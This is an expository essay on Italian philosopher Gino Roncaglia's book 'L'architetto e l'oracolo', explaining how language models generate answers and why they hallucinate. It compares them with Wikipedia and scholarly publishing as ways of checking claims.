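# Gino Roncaglia on the reliability and sources of AI-generated answers

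## Roncaglia's book and its two models of organised knowledge

Gino Roncaglia (born 1960) is an Italian philosopher who works on digital publishing and on the philosophy of information, the study of what information is and how people produce, organise and use it. He teaches at Roma Tre University in Rome. In October 2023 he published *L'architetto e l'oracolo* ("The Architect and the Oracle"), a book about digital forms of knowledge from the first electronic encyclopedias to ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI had released less than a year before. Much of the book compares encyclopedias, which people make by sorting and checking what goes into them, with systems like ChatGPT, which compose each answer afresh using statistical patterns from a very large collection of texts. Roncaglia thinks this difference explains a good deal about why such answers go wrong, but he still thinks highly of the technology.

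According to the curriculum vitae on the Università di Roma Tre site, Roncaglia wrote his degree thesis on Leibniz's modal logic (the logic of possibility and necessity) and his doctoral thesis on the logic of German scholastic philosophers. From 1983 to 1995 he worked as a documentalist and librarian in the historical archive of the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house of the Italian parliament, where from 1990 he ran the project to digitise the archive's inventories and documents. He would later assign this kind of work to his "architect". He moved to the University of Tuscia in 1996 and to Roma Tre in 2020. Sources differ on his rank. Imminent's *Between the Architect and the Oracle*, an undated interview on the translation company Translated's site, lists him as associate professor, which he was from 2015. Università di Roma Tor Vergata's *Gino Roncaglia* dates his promotion to full professor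 to 1 November 2024, and Enel's *Gino Roncaglia*, a short biography that lists a 2025 book, gives the newer title.

Outside his university work, Roncaglia helped found Liber Liber in 1993. The association runs Progetto Manuzio, a free online library. He told ELR, a site that interviews people in digital publishing, that the handouts from Liber Liber's early internet courses grew into a manual that sold about 75,000 copies over six editions.

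In the same 2018 interview, Roncaglia describes the book he had just published, *L'età della frammentazione* ("The Age of Fragmentation"). Online content mostly comes in short pieces, but he calls the common belief that this is in the nature of the medium an unfounded myth, since digital technology can encode a long novel as easily as a short message. He worried that schools were teaching pupils to handle fragments and neglecting the skill of putting them back together into something long and structured.

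The 2018 book also gives a half-joking history of the web, which Colasanti (2024) retells in *Il sapere digitale*. Early users were hunter-gatherers who searched for scarce content over slow connections and consumed it offline in the caves of their own computers. Then came settlement, with websites and more plentiful but static content, followed by an age of aggregators and social networks, in which content was fast-moving and fragmented. The age of cathedrals should come next, when people build large and complex structures of knowledge. *L'architetto e l'oracolo* continues the story by considering who, or what, will build these structures.

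### The book

The contents page from the publisher, Laterza, lists 21 short chapters in four parts. Part I runs from the idea of a world encyclopedia through the CD-ROM encyclopedias of the 1990s to Wikipedia. In chapter 6, "Wikipedia funziona?" ("Does Wikipedia work?"), Roncaglia gives a largely favourable answer. Part II covers generative AI, which produces text, images or other content on request. It opens with chapter 8, "Architetti, oracoli, pappagalli" ("Architects, Oracles, Parrots"). The parrots refer to the well-known description of language models as "stochastic parrots", which Roncaglia rejects. Chapter 11, "Allucinazioni e pregiudizi" ("Hallucinations and Prejudices"), covers plausible but false output and the biases that models pick up from their source texts.

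The other two parts are less directly about reliability. Part III is about personal memories in digital form. Part IV covers science fiction about libraries, including Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* cycle and *The Virtual Librarian* by Ted and Bob Rockwell. In the Rockwells' novel, a software librarian starts to make unpredictable errors because it has no working relationship with human researchers. Turbanti (2024), in *Tra semantizzazione del sapere e “fantasia” generativa*, likens these errors to the hallucinations of current AI systems.

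The catalogue entry for Roncaglia's *L'architetto e l'oracolo* (2023) describes a journey from the traditional architectural model of knowledge to "new statistical oracles such as ChatGPT". The Architect and the Oracle come from the *Matrix* films, where they are artificial intelligences of very different kinds. Roncaglia describes the Architect to Imminent as an elderly white man in an immaculate office at the top of a skyscraper, who stands for knowledge as order and power. He describes the Oracle as a Black woman who receives visitors in her kitchen and works through empathy. Capaccioni (2025), in a review also titled *L'architetto e l'oracolo*, adds that the plot forces the two to collaborate.

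### What each model does well

The architect stands for the attempt to organise knowledge as systematically as possible and keep it under control. Examples include encyclopedias, library catalogues and the school system, with its grade levels, subjects and textbooks, which is the example Roncaglia develops for Imminent. The strength of this model is its stability, which helps it pass settled knowledge from one generation to the next and give people common standards for comparing results. It copes badly with subjects that are new or have no clear borders. Schools know how to teach an established body of literature but are much less sure what to do about AI, because the field changes before they can finish a syllabus.

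It is also expensive. The book's test case is the semantic web, a long-running project to label online data so that machines can interpret it. The labels depend on ontologies, formal descriptions of the kinds of things that exist in a field and the relations between them. Someone has to write and apply these descriptions. Turbanti reports Roncaglia's conclusion that the work proved too costly to carry out on a large scale, especially for the great majority of web data, which is unstructured. Large semantic web portals do exist, but she points out that they draw on library catalogues and other sources that were already structured. In the book's conclusions, Roncaglia writes that new information appears so fast that trying to label every item is nearly hopeless.

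Roncaglia uses the oracle as an image for systems that do without the labels. A generative model can absorb and use enormous quantities of poorly organised text, and he finds the results surprisingly effective. In chapter 8 he writes that the oracle has turned out to be too good for the architect simply to dismiss. But relying on such a system means giving up control, since nobody can fully trace how it gets from its source texts to a given answer.

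The division is less clear-cut than the title suggests. Colasanti places Wikipedia somewhere between the two models, since it has an architect's structure but owes its quality to countless revisions by undirected contributors. This is a reviewer's reading, though a fair one, and it shows that a lack of central planning does not by itself make knowledge unreliable.

### How a language model writes an answer

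Understanding why Roncaglia chose the image of an oracle requires a rough idea of how generative AI works. He explains this in *Intelligenze artificiali generative e mediazione informativa* (Roncaglia, 2023), an introduction for librarians published in June, four months before the book.

ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of a text. A neural network consists of many simple computing units joined by adjustable numerical weights. The developers begin with a training corpus, the collection of texts from which the model learns. They clean it and cut it into tokens, the units that the model processes. A token may be a word, part of a word or a single character. The Italian word *dinosauro* might become "dino" and "sauro", or "dino", "saur" and "o". The network then predicts each token in the corpus from the ones before it, and the training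 procedure repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error.

Each token acquires a long list of numbers, called its embedding, which reflects how the corpus uses that token. Tokens with similar uses end up with similar numbers. A mechanism called attention then adapts the numbers to the context. Roncaglia's example is *pesca*, which means both "peach" and "fishing" in Italian. The numbers for *pesca* shift towards those for "orange" and "apple" when "fruit" or "juice" is nearby, and towards those for "hunting" and "sport" when "fish" or "net" is. No one has to enter the two meanings in a dictionary. The individual numbers seldom correspond to a recognised grammatical category.

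Vivarelli (2024), in another review that borrows the book's title, *L'architetto e l'oracolo*, notes that the book's three epigraphs go from the 350 million characters of an encyclopedia commissioned by a Chinese emperor to about four billion for Wikipedia and many hundreds of billions for a training corpus.

When a user types a request, or prompt, the model predicts the next token, adds it to the text, and repeats this until the answer is complete. A setting called temperature controls how often it chooses a slightly less likely token instead of the most likely one. At a temperature of zero it always chooses the most likely token, and Roncaglia cites the finding that a temperature of about 0.8 gives more interesting answers. After the initial training, developers usually add a stage in which people approve or reject sample answers and the model's weights are adjusted accordingly.

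The model does not look anything up during this process. It generates text instead of retrieving it, and most of what Roncaglia says about reliability depends on this difference. A library catalogue or a search engine leads the user to a document that existed before the question, usually with an author and a date, and the user can open it and read what surrounds the relevant passage. A language model composes a text that may never have existed before. Roncaglia is firm that the model neither copies its corpus mechanically nor extracts from it the passages most relevant to the prompt. If someone asks for the year of a battle, a catalogue leads them to a history book, while a model produces the digits that its weights make likely after those words. The digits will often be right, because the corpus mentions the battle many times, but they are not taken from any particular page.

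In the book, Roncaglia applies the same distinction to archives, in a passage that Turbanti quotes at length. The architect sees an archive as a structure, ordered or still to be ordered, whose arrangement should reflect the institution that produced it. To the oracle, it is raw material to absorb and reuse in new forms. The oracle leaves the work of preserving documents, describing them and finding specific ones to the architect. This work also secures provenance, the record of where a statement comes from and who stands behind it. A retrieved document carries at least some of that record, but generated text has none unless something else in the system supplies it.

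Designers can combine the two operations. In 2023 Microsoft's search engine Bing was running web searches and adding the results to the user's prompt for the model to use in its answer. The added material extends the question without changing the model's weights. The general method is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), and Roncaglia considers it the most promising line of research for bringing architect and oracle together.

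### How far the image holds

In June 2023 Roncaglia wrote that GPT and ChatGPT work as complex statistical oracles, and in the book, a few months later, he called them "probabilistic" oracles. He has since qualified the comparison. In a written exchange at the end of Vivarelli's review, from November 2024, he calls the pair of figures "only a metaphor" and says that generative AI is not wholly oracular. His first reason is that researchers know a lot about the mechanisms, including the weights and embeddings, so the system is a grey box rather than a black one. The second is that the quality of its output depends on things people can in principle specify, such as the corpus, the amount and type of human-supervised training, the network's design and the wording of the prompt.

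In his interview with Imminent, Roncaglia says that generative AI is hard to predict and explain and marks a profound change of paradigm, but "I wouldn't say it works like an oracle". Taken literally, this contradicts his sentence of June 2023, but his position has changed less than his wording. He still contrasts a systematic, controlled way of organising knowledge with a statistical one that cannot be described deterministically. The weaker version is also easier to defend, because better texts can improve a language model but could not have improved the oracle at Delphi. Another problem with the image, which he does not raise in either interview, is that people consult an oracle because they expect it to know the truth.

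Roncaglia has consistently argued that the oracle and the architect should work together. He made the case to librarians in his November 2023 talk *Intelligenza artificiale in biblioteca*, and the book ends with the same hope. "The oracle must not destroy the architect", he tells Imminent, speaking of schools, where AI can tailor lessons to each pupil but could leave pupils with little in common. Some of the collaboration he has in mind is mundane. In the last of the nine theses that close Part II, he predicts that generative systems will produce metadata, the descriptive labels on which catalogues depend, for very large databases. This would automate the most tedious part of the architect's work, on a scale that the semantic web could not manage.

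Roncaglia told Vivarelli that some readers, including competent ones, regard generative AI as a sort of bluff that commercial interests have inflated. He thinks they are profoundly wrong, although he allows that speculative bubbles may burst. He has since returned to the subject in an introductory book, *Filosofia dell'intelligenza artificiale* (2025), and in a Corriere del Ticino interview, *L'AI tra tecnologia e filosofia* (2026), on why the development of AI needs a philosophical perspective.

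Generated answers pose four problems for someone who wants a question answered. The answer may be false and still read as well as a true one. It may have no source, or cite one that does not exist. Its origins are opaque, because even the programmers cannot follow what happens in the middle layers of the network and because companies have disclosed less and less about their training corpora. Roncaglia describes these first three problems in the June 2023 article, along with others such as copyright and the handling of personal data. The fourth is readers' misplaced trust. He observes in the same article that hallucinations become especially serious once people treat such a system as a source of information.

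## Why a language model's answer can be false, unsourced and hard to inspect

### Electric light in medieval Florence

Roncaglia's main example of a hallucination is ChatGPT 3.5's reply, on 20 December 2022, to a request for an academic article with a bibliography on the effects of introducing electric light in medieval Florence. ChatGPT wrote that electricity had lengthened the working day, lit the city at night and encouraged new forms of visual art. The bibliography included an essay by Leonardo da Vinci on the impact of electricity on the arts.

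In his June 2023 article *Intelligenze artificiali generative e mediazione informativa*, Roncaglia compares this to a badly prepared student trying to write a plausible answer to a trick question. He hopes that a system that looked for relevant information in reliable sources would have replied that medieval Florence had no electricity. ChatGPT "constructed" an answer instead. The Leonardo entry, which cites an essay that does not exist, illustrates this. Leonardo is a likely name in a text about Florence, art and inventions, and an essay on the impact of one thing on another is a likely item in a bibliography.

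By 8 April 2023 the newer GPT-4 no longer made this mistake. It apologised to Roncaglia, pointed out an error in the request and dated electric lighting to the nineteenth century. He credits the larger corpus and the greater number of parameters (the adjustable weights), but guesses that human-supervised training may have mattered more, because users were constantly trying to trick the system and its trainers had to make it less naive in general. He is more certain that the mechanism had stayed basically the same, and that GPT-4 constructed its correct answer much as ChatGPT 3.5 had constructed the false one. A correct answer is therefore no evidence that the system consulted any source.

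Roncaglia defines hallucination more broadly than most researchers, who keep the term for plausible falsehoods. His definition covers text that contains wrong information, puts forward socially or ethically unacceptable views, or seems to express emotions or a will of the system's own. These problems have different remedies. A filter can block an insult by recognising the words, but it can't catch a false date that way because the wording looks the same as for a true one. Plausible falsehoods are the kind of hallucination that matters for the reliability of answers.

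Santangelo, Sissa and Borghi (2025) explain the same errors differently in *Critica di Chatgpt*. They borrow a comparison from the writer Ted Chiang, who likened ChatGPT to a faulty photocopier. In 2013 workers at a German construction company copied a floor plan with three rooms of 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42 square metres, and on the copy all three measured 14.13. To save space, the machine had stored one label and used it three times. On this view, a language model is a compressed version of its source texts, and hallucinations replace the detail lost in compression. The comparison suits facts that were in the corpus, such as the size of a room. It suits the Florence example less well, because there was no original text about Leonardo and electricity for the model to compress. Roncaglia's "construction" covers both cases.

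### What goes into the choice of a token

A small calculation shows how a model can produce a false statement without any malfunction. Suppose the text so far is "Electric light came to Florence in the", and the model gives a score of 2 to "nineteenth", 1 to "twentieth" and 0 to "fifteenth". (The scores are invented, and a real model would score many thousands of tokens.) The standard formula turns scores into probabilities:

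$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, $T$ is the temperature and $p_i$ is the probability that the model chooses that token. At a temperature of 1, the three exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each by the total gives probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%. At 0.8, the temperature Roncaglia mentions, the probabilities become 73%, 21% and 6%. The model would still write "fifteenth" about once in seventeen attempts.

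Lowering the temperature makes the most probable token more likely to be chosen but never changes the ranking of tokens. If the false premise in the question had made "fifteenth" the most probable token, a lower temperature would have made the error more frequent. Roncaglia reports that Microsoft's Bing offered users a choice of "creative", "balanced" and "precise" answers, which corresponded to progressively lower temperatures. The name "precise" overstated the effect of that setting, which makes answers more consistent whether or not they are accurate.

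Roncaglia simplifies when he describes temperature as how often the system picks a lower-scoring word. In the formula, temperature is a number that divides the scores, so the frequency also depends on the scores themselves. At a temperature of 0.8, the model in the example passes over its top token about 27% of the time, but with scores of 5, 1 and 0 it would do so less than 1% of the time. His argument depends only on chance playing a part in the choice, which it does. Santangelo and colleagues describe a Colombian case in which a judge had used ChatGPT's answers to four questions in a ruling. The law professor Juan David Gutiérrez asked ChatGPT the same four questions and got slightly different answers.

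The formula contains scores and a temperature, but no record of a source. The scores depend on weights that training adjusted across the whole corpus, and the weights are not labelled by document. Roncaglia writes that the system neither copies nor extracts. He does not state that a model by itself has no provenance to show, but that is a short inference from what he wrote. If someone asks for references, the model generates them the same way as everything else. When Gutiérrez asked for rulings of Colombia's Constitutional Court that supported the answers, ChatGPT invented the facts and reasoning of one ruling and cited another that did not exist.

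Although a language model does not generate text by copying, it can reproduce a passage word for word if its training corpus repeats that passage often enough. Even then, the passage comes without a reliable indication of its source. Someone with access to the corpus can search it afterwards for texts that match an answer and may find a likely source, but most users do not have that access.

### Two kinds of opacity

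Generated answers are hard to inspect partly because companies keep their corpora and methods secret, although they could publish them. The network itself also makes answers hard to inspect, and publication would not change that.

Roncaglia calls the middle layers opaque because the network changes its weights automatically during training, and the programmers do not know the states of individual artificial neurons. They do know roughly what the layers are for. In an image-recognition system, for instance, the lower layers learn features such as edges and colours, and the higher ones learn objects or concepts. But Colasanti explains in his review of the book that nobody knows why particular nodes end up with particular values, or how to match the concepts of grammar and meaning to definite structures in the network.

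The 2023 description is too strong if taken literally, because a developer can print out every weight, though it is hard to say what the numbers mean. Roncaglia's later phrase "grey box", from his 2024 exchange with Vivarelli, is more accurate. He lists activation functions, the rules that determine how strongly each unit responds to its input, among the things that researchers understand. But knowing how networks work in general does not explain a particular answer, so it is little help to a reader who wants to know why Leonardo appeared in the bibliography.

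Companies became secretive more recently. Developers trained the first versions of GPT and Google's BERT on BookCorpus, a public collection of about 11,000 self-published books that their authors had given away online. For GPT-3, OpenAI used a filtered version of Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. By 2023 Roncaglia was worried that companies were starting to keep their corpora, methods and network designs secret. He remarks that OpenAI had started with a non-commercial policy and become not very open. It had also never said how it used people's conversations for further training, although he thought the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons were evidently there partly for that.

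A change of law or company policy could open a model's training corpus to outsiders. They could then check what the model had learned from, but they still would not know which texts had shaped a given answer.

### Bias

Closed corpora also make bias harder to find. Roncaglia uses "bias" to mean a systematic distortion in the data or the model that makes the results distorted or unreliable. If asked to make up a story, ChatGPT will probably use Western names and a main character who does not belong to an ethnic or religious minority. If the story is about an actress, she will probably be very beautiful. Fact-checking would not reveal this bias, because the characters are fictional. Readers can see the pattern only by comparing many stories or examining the texts the model was trained on.

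Human-supervised training can add more biases, because the people who judge sample answers have prejudices too. Some users may also see efforts to make answers inclusive as bias, and Roncaglia mentions the American argument over whether ChatGPT favours the Democrats. He worries that people will deliberately train models to defend false or unacceptable views. He thinks such models would be fairly easy to build as long as they did not need too much computing power, which tends to get cheaper.

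The architect's works also contain bias. Turbanti observes that gender and cultural prejudice and commercial and political interests affect Wikipedia, and that the same biases appear in training corpora.

### Whether hallucinations can be eliminated

Roncaglia names three ways to reduce hallucinations: supervised training, filters that check the output, and additional context from verified sources. He writes that these can certainly limit hallucinations but cannot eliminate them, because they are partly a product of how generative systems construct answers. He does not offer a proof, but theorists have since published mathematical results that support him, with some important qualifications.

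Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) open *Why Language Models Hallucinate* with a question about the first author. They asked the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. They also asked ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Meta's Llama for the title of his doctoral dissertation. None of the three searched the web, and each produced a different false title. These examples from May 2025 do not establish an error rate, but they are the same type of mistake as Leonardo's essay.

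The paper's explanation starts from an easier task than writing, which is to judge whether a given statement is valid. Any language model can do this job in a crude way. One takes the probability that the model gives to the statement and counts the statement as valid if the probability is above a certain threshold. A model that often fails at this must also make errors when it generates statements:

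$$\text{err} \geq 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

The left side is the share of generated statements that are wrong. The term $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ ("is it valid") is the share of mistakes in the judging task, where half the statements are valid and half are errors. $|V|/|E|$ is the number of possible valid statements divided by the number of possible errors, and $\delta$ measures the model's miscalibration, which is usually small after the initial training. For birthdays, $|V|/|E|$ is tiny because each person has one correct date and 364 wrong ones. If a model misjudges 10% of statements about birthdays, nearly 20% of those it generates will be wrong.

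Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can learn one only if it appears in the corpus, and a single mention is weak evidence. If 20% of the birthdays in a corpus appear exactly once, the theory predicts that a model will hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays after its initial training, even if the corpus contains no errors. This may also explain why GPT-4 could get Florence right while later models failed on the dissertation. The history of electricity appears in many texts and is consistent with everything else in them about the Middle Ages, whereas a model couldn't work out the title of a dissertation from the rest of the corpus.

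Kalai and colleagues explain the errors somewhat differently from Roncaglia, who blames the way the system constructs its answers. They trace errors to training, which fits the model to the general distribution of language. Their proof does not depend on next-token prediction, so a system that produced whole sentences at once would have the same problem.

They also show that "cannot eliminate" is too strong without a further condition. A model that always replied "I don't know" would make no errors, and neither would one that only recited an error-free corpus. Both would be nearly useless, but a practical model could at least decline to answer more often. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this, because most give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. A model with a 30% chance of being right can expect 0.3 points from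 guessing and none from abstaining. If a wrong answer lost a point, guessing would average −0.4 points and abstaining would be better. They want the main tests to stop penalising uncertainty, and think that extra tests for hallucination will achieve little while the others reward guessing. The tests are hardly the only cause, though, since OpenAI, where three of the four authors work, decides for itself what to train its models for.

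Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, come closer to Roncaglia's reasoning. They define innovation as the probability that a model gives to statements outside its training data. In their simplified setting there are no prompts, every statement in the training data is true, and a hallucination is any statement that the source of that data could never produce. A model that hallucinates must therefore be innovating. They also prove that, with high probability, a model that innovates will hallucinate.

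To see the idea behind the second result, suppose there are at most $K$ facts and a far larger number $|U|$ of statements that the corpus does not contain, and that nothing in the corpus makes one of these statements more likely to be a fact than another. Each then has at most a $K/|U|$ chance of being true. If that fraction is one in a thousand and a model innovates 10% of the time, then on average at least 9.99% of its output will be hallucination. A larger corpus may reduce innovation, but it cannot by itself remove hallucination from a model that still innovates. Kalai and Santosh Vempala had earlier needed an extra assumption to show this.

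The theorem depends heavily on the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. This is reasonable for birthdays, but a model that has learned arithmetic can correctly add two numbers whose sum appears nowhere in its corpus. The theorem therefore does not show that everything new in a model's output is likely to be false. For arbitrary facts, though, it supports what Roncaglia wrote in 2023. A system that goes beyond its texts, and does not abstain when it lacks evidence, will sometimes be wrong. The frequency of these errors is a separate matter, and he expected it to fall. He would not have trusted the systems of 2023 with a librarian's reference work or his credit card number, but he added that these limitations might well be temporary.

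### Parrots

A literal parrot that had heard only true sentences would repeat only true sentences. Hallucinations about arbitrary facts are therefore a reason to doubt that language models simply repeat what they have read, which is how Roncaglia understands the phrase "stochastic parrots". The linguist Emily Bender and her colleagues introduced the phrase in 2021, in a paper on the dangers of very large models. According to Turbanti, Roncaglia replies in the book that tokens are very small, and a system that builds its answers from parts of words is not quoting.

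This answers only part of the criticism. Bender and her colleagues had already allowed for the probabilities by using the word "stochastic", which means governed by chance. Their more serious charge is that the system handles words without access to their meaning. Roncaglia addresses this in the June 2023 article by distinguishing two senses of "semantics". The philosopher Charles Morris defined it as the study of how signs relate to the outside world. Roncaglia accepts that embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens, belong to syntax under this definition, because they reflect only relations within language. The linguist Michel Bréal defined semantics as the study of meaning. Roncaglia thinks the critics are wrong in this second sense, since embeddings incorporate an enormous amount of information about how people use words. Wittgenstein and many later philosophers closely linked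 a word's meaning to its use, and Roncaglia suggests that models like GPT partly formalise that idea, producing what he calls a "quantitative semantics".

He also doubts that human language is as different as the critics assume. The best programs for identifying the author of an anonymous text count sequences of two or three characters, rather than relying on vocabulary or sentence length as one might expect. He takes this as a hint that statistical mechanisms may play some part in human writing too. He does not conclude that language models are conscious or understand texts as people do, and he calls it misleading to attribute intentions to them.

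Italian critics have continued to defend the description of language models as parrots. *Omini di burro* (2025), an essay on generative AI in schools and universities, accepts the label and denies that the systems have access to meaning "in the proper sense", which it defines as the relation between linguistic forms and something outside them. Roncaglia had already conceded that they lack access to meaning in this sense, which is Morris's. Much of the disagreement is therefore about which relation should be called meaning.

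Santangelo and colleagues are less settled. They list Roncaglia in a note among the opponents of the "parrot" label, but the opponent they quote at length is Giuseppe Attardi, a computer scientist at the University of Pisa. Attardi argues that models calculate a probability distribution for the next word rather than stick pieces of sentences together, and that abilities such as translating and summarising come from repeating this simple operation on a vast scale. Santangelo and colleagues nevertheless call the output a sophisticated collage of other people's words if models have no access to semantics. They also give an argument for the other side. Someone who hears that a friend has a cat, and has never seen the animal, understands "cat" mainly by its contrast with words like "dog", and a statistical model might grasp that contrast too. They think that those who accept the label want people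 to distrust machine output, while those who reject it tend to expect great benefits. Roncaglia does not fit this division very well, because he rejects the label but also distrusts the output.

The concession about Morris matters more for reliability than the label does. A model may be excellent at using the words "Leonardo" and "essay" as people do, yet its training text gives it no way to check whether the essay exists.

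### The charge of bluff

Roncaglia told Vivarelli in 2024 that people who regard generative AI as a bluff underestimate how much researchers had achieved in a short time, since the transformer, the network design behind these systems, dates only from 2017. He considered the systems still in their infancy and pointed to a year of advances in logical reasoning, small models, and models that handle images as well as text. As for a possible financial bubble, he recalled that the dot-com crash at the end of 2000 came almost exactly when the internet was growing fastest, so investors can lose money on a technology that works.

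*Critica di ChatGPT* questions the evidence for such progress, including the American bar exam, on which researchers reported in 2023 that GPT-4 had scored about 297 points, well above the pass mark everywhere. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan objected that GPT-4 had trained on material from which the examiners drew their questions, and might have memorised the answers. If so, the model was behaving more like a parrot than Roncaglia allows. The objection is sound for any test whose answers were already in the training data, but it doesn't apply to success on problems that nobody had solved when the model was trained.

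## How Wikipedia and scholarly publishing check claims

Like a language model's answers, most Wikipedia edits reach readers unchecked, since a change normally appears as soon as its author saves it. Roncaglia still considers Wikipedia reasonably reliable because other people can check and change a sentence once it is there.

### Why Wikipedia mostly works

In *Encyclopedias and encyclopedism in the era of the Web* (2021), an article that anticipates the early chapters of his book, Roncaglia asks where an encyclopedia gets its authority. A traditional encyclopedia gets it from its authors, with recognised experts writing the main entries and a small professional staff vouching for the rest. Wikipedia's entries have no single identifiable author, so their authority has to come from the collaborative process of writing and reviewing them. Wikipedia's founders, Jimmy Wales and Larry Sanger, had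 first launched Nupedia in March 2000, with expert authors and peer review by other experts, but it produced few entries. Wikipedia started on Nupedia's server on 15 January 2001.

Wikipedia's checking process depends on software that keeps every version of every entry. Some people deliberately add false information, but most users mean well, and anyone who notices a bad edit can restore the previous version. Administrators can block the network address behind a bad edit or temporarily lock a disputed entry. The more people work on an entry, the more likely it is that one of them knows the subject. Roncaglia says this is why the English edition is on average more complete and reliable than the others.

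Wikipedia's editors also fill gaps this way. Roncaglia points out in the book that the Italian Wikipedia had no entry on Albert Ducrocq, a French pioneer of cybernetics who built an "electronic informer" for career advice in the 1950s. By the time Turbanti wrote her review in 2024, the Italian edition had an entry on him, but the English edition still did not.

Editors also have to agree on what to write. Roncaglia's example is an entry on the Arab-Israeli conflict, where an Israeli and a Palestinian must negotiate a common text, usually on the entry's talk page. Wikipedia asks both to write from a neutral point of view. He thinks complete neutrality is unattainable and may not even exist, so contributors have to pretend that it does and aim for it anyway. He calls such a goal a "regulative ideal" and would like Wikipedia to say openly that neutrality is one. Sanger left the project because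 he thought its results were biased, and later accused it of favouring the left. Roncaglia replies that Sanger's own right-wing views have often influenced his rival encyclopedias.

Roncaglia also thinks it is out of date to call Wikipedia's contributors amateurs. As Wikipedia's reputation grew, more experts used it and corrected entries in their own fields. Librarians and teachers have organised projects to improve it, and final-year medical students at the University of California have edited medical entries for course credit. He does not estimate what share of the editing experts do.

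### The comparison with Britannica

Roncaglia's main evidence that Wikipedia is reliable is the journal Nature's December 2005 comparison of it with Encyclopaedia Britannica. Nature's news staff sent experts 50 pairs of entries on a range of scientific topics, one from each website, without saying which entry came from which site. They received 42 usable reviews. The reviewers found four serious errors in each encyclopedia, such as misinterpretations of important concepts. They also found 162 factual errors, omissions or misleading statements in Wikipedia and 123 in Britannica, an average of about four per Wikipedia entry and three per Britannica entry.

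Roncaglia describes the difference in errors between Wikipedia and Encyclopædia Britannica as minimal, with a slight advantage for Britannica. In *Fatally Flawed* (2006), a long rebuttal, Britannica objected that a third more errors is a large difference. The exact ratio depends partly on one entry, about the chemist Dmitry Mendeleev, which had 19 errors in Wikipedia and 8 in Britannica. Without it, Wikipedia had 24% more errors instead of 32%.

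The company had more serious complaints about the method. One reviewer had seen only the 350-word introduction to Britannica's 6,000-word article on lipids, and Nature had counted as omissions points that the rest of the article covered. The "article" on the aldol reaction in organic chemistry consisted of passages from two entries, joined by text that Britannica believed Nature's editors had written. Nature had also taken its reviewers' word for what was an error. One of them objected to Britannica's spelling of the Italian town of Crotone, which was correct. The company asked for the reviewers' full reports and for a retraction.

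Nature (2006) refused to retract. It admitted that it had not checked the reviewers' assertions, but argued that any mistakes would have affected both encyclopedias equally because the reviewers did not know which one they were reading. This answer is good for the spelling of Crotone but less convincing for the lipids. Nature said it had used excerpts from both encyclopedias to make the lengths comparable, but a shortened article will seem to leave things out, and if Britannica's articles needed more cutting, the procedure favoured Wikipedia.

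The comparison therefore shows only that Wikipedia's science entries were in the same range as Britannica's in 2005. It did not cover politics, living people or the smaller language editions. Roncaglia knows that the comparison started an endless debate, and he cites a 2008 study that was far less favourable to Wikipedia. He concludes that most of what Wikipedia contains is reasonably reliable, but that any particular statement in it is more likely to be wrong than one in a traditional encyclopedia.

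Turbanti's account of the book's chapter also includes the possibility that some of Wikipedia's errors can be much more serious than those of a traditional encyclopedia. Not long before Nature's test, a Wikipedia article had falsely suggested that a former assistant to Senator Robert Kennedy might have been involved in Kennedy's assassination. An average over 42 science entries doesn't measure the risk of an error like that.

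Roncaglia also concedes that Wikipedia and training corpora share systematic biases. He attributes the gender bias partly to most contributors being men, and adds that even collaborative review procedures may produce biased results. Continuous revision does little to correct such biases, because editors fix what looks wrong to them, and a bias that most of them share will not look wrong to them.

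### Whether Wikipedia still follows the architect's model

Colasanti places Wikipedia between the architect's model and the oracle's. He compares its growth to Darwinian evolution, in which complex order arises without a designer. The best revisions survive, and more competition produces better entries. He considers this way of organising knowledge more obscure than the architect's and sees a more pronounced form of it in generative AI.

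The failure of Nupedia, which was more planned than Wikipedia, supports the first part of his argument. Even Wikipedia's founding principles are open to revision. The last of its five "pillars" is that it has no firm rules. The wording made an exception for the five pillars themselves until September 2010, when editors removed it after a lively debate.

But Roncaglia could tell this story only because Wikipedia, though it lacks an architect's central control, keeps the old wording in the page's history. No comparable record explains why a language model's weights favour one word over another, so "obscure" fits the model much better than Wikipedia. Evolution is also a loose comparison, because mutations are random, whereas editors know what an encyclopedia is supposed to look like. Roncaglia remarks that the traditional idea of an encyclopedia is still easy to recognise in their work.

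### One date by three routes

The following comparison of Wikipedia, scholarly publishing and chatbots is reconstructed from Roncaglia's separate remarks about authorship, revision and how models generate text. He does not make the comparison himself. The example is the simple claim that Wikipedia began in 2001.

Suppose a reader finds this date in a Wikipedia article. Wikipedia requires editors to cite reliable sources, so the date should have a footnote, and the reader can check whether the source gives the same year. The reader can also see if the footnote is missing. The page history shows which account added the date, when, and what the sentence said before, although the account may not reveal a real name. Any arguments between editors about the date will probably be on the talk page. Unless the page is locked, anyone who finds a mistake can correct it within a minute for all later readers,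 though someone else can restore the mistake just as quickly.

Roncaglia's 2021 article is an example of scholarly publishing. The reader can see who is responsible for the date, where he works and what he has read, including a 2013 analysis of Wikipedia's origins. The first page also shows that the journal received the article on 2 June and accepted it on 28 June. Between receiving a submission and accepting it, many journals ask specialists, called peer reviewers, to check it, but readers seldom see their reports.

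Mistakes still get through. Vivarelli's review of Roncaglia's book in an Italian library journal wrongly gives 2005 as the year Wikipedia began. A reader who notices the error cannot change it but can write to the journal, whose editors can publish a correction. Copies already downloaded will stay wrong. If an article has serious faults, the journal can retract it, announcing that readers should no longer rely on it. The publisher makes this decision, so when Britannica wanted Nature's article retracted, Nature could keep it and add a note about the dispute. By then, Wikipedia and Britannica had already corrected some of the entries that Nature's reviewers had criticised.

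A chatbot that does not search for documents will very probably answer 2001 as well, because so many texts in its training corpus give that year. The reader can inspect only the answer. If the reader asks for a source, the chatbot generates more text, which may name a real book or an invented one. Repeating the question can expose an inconsistency, as it did with Adam Kalai's birthday, but identical answers would show only that the model is consistent.

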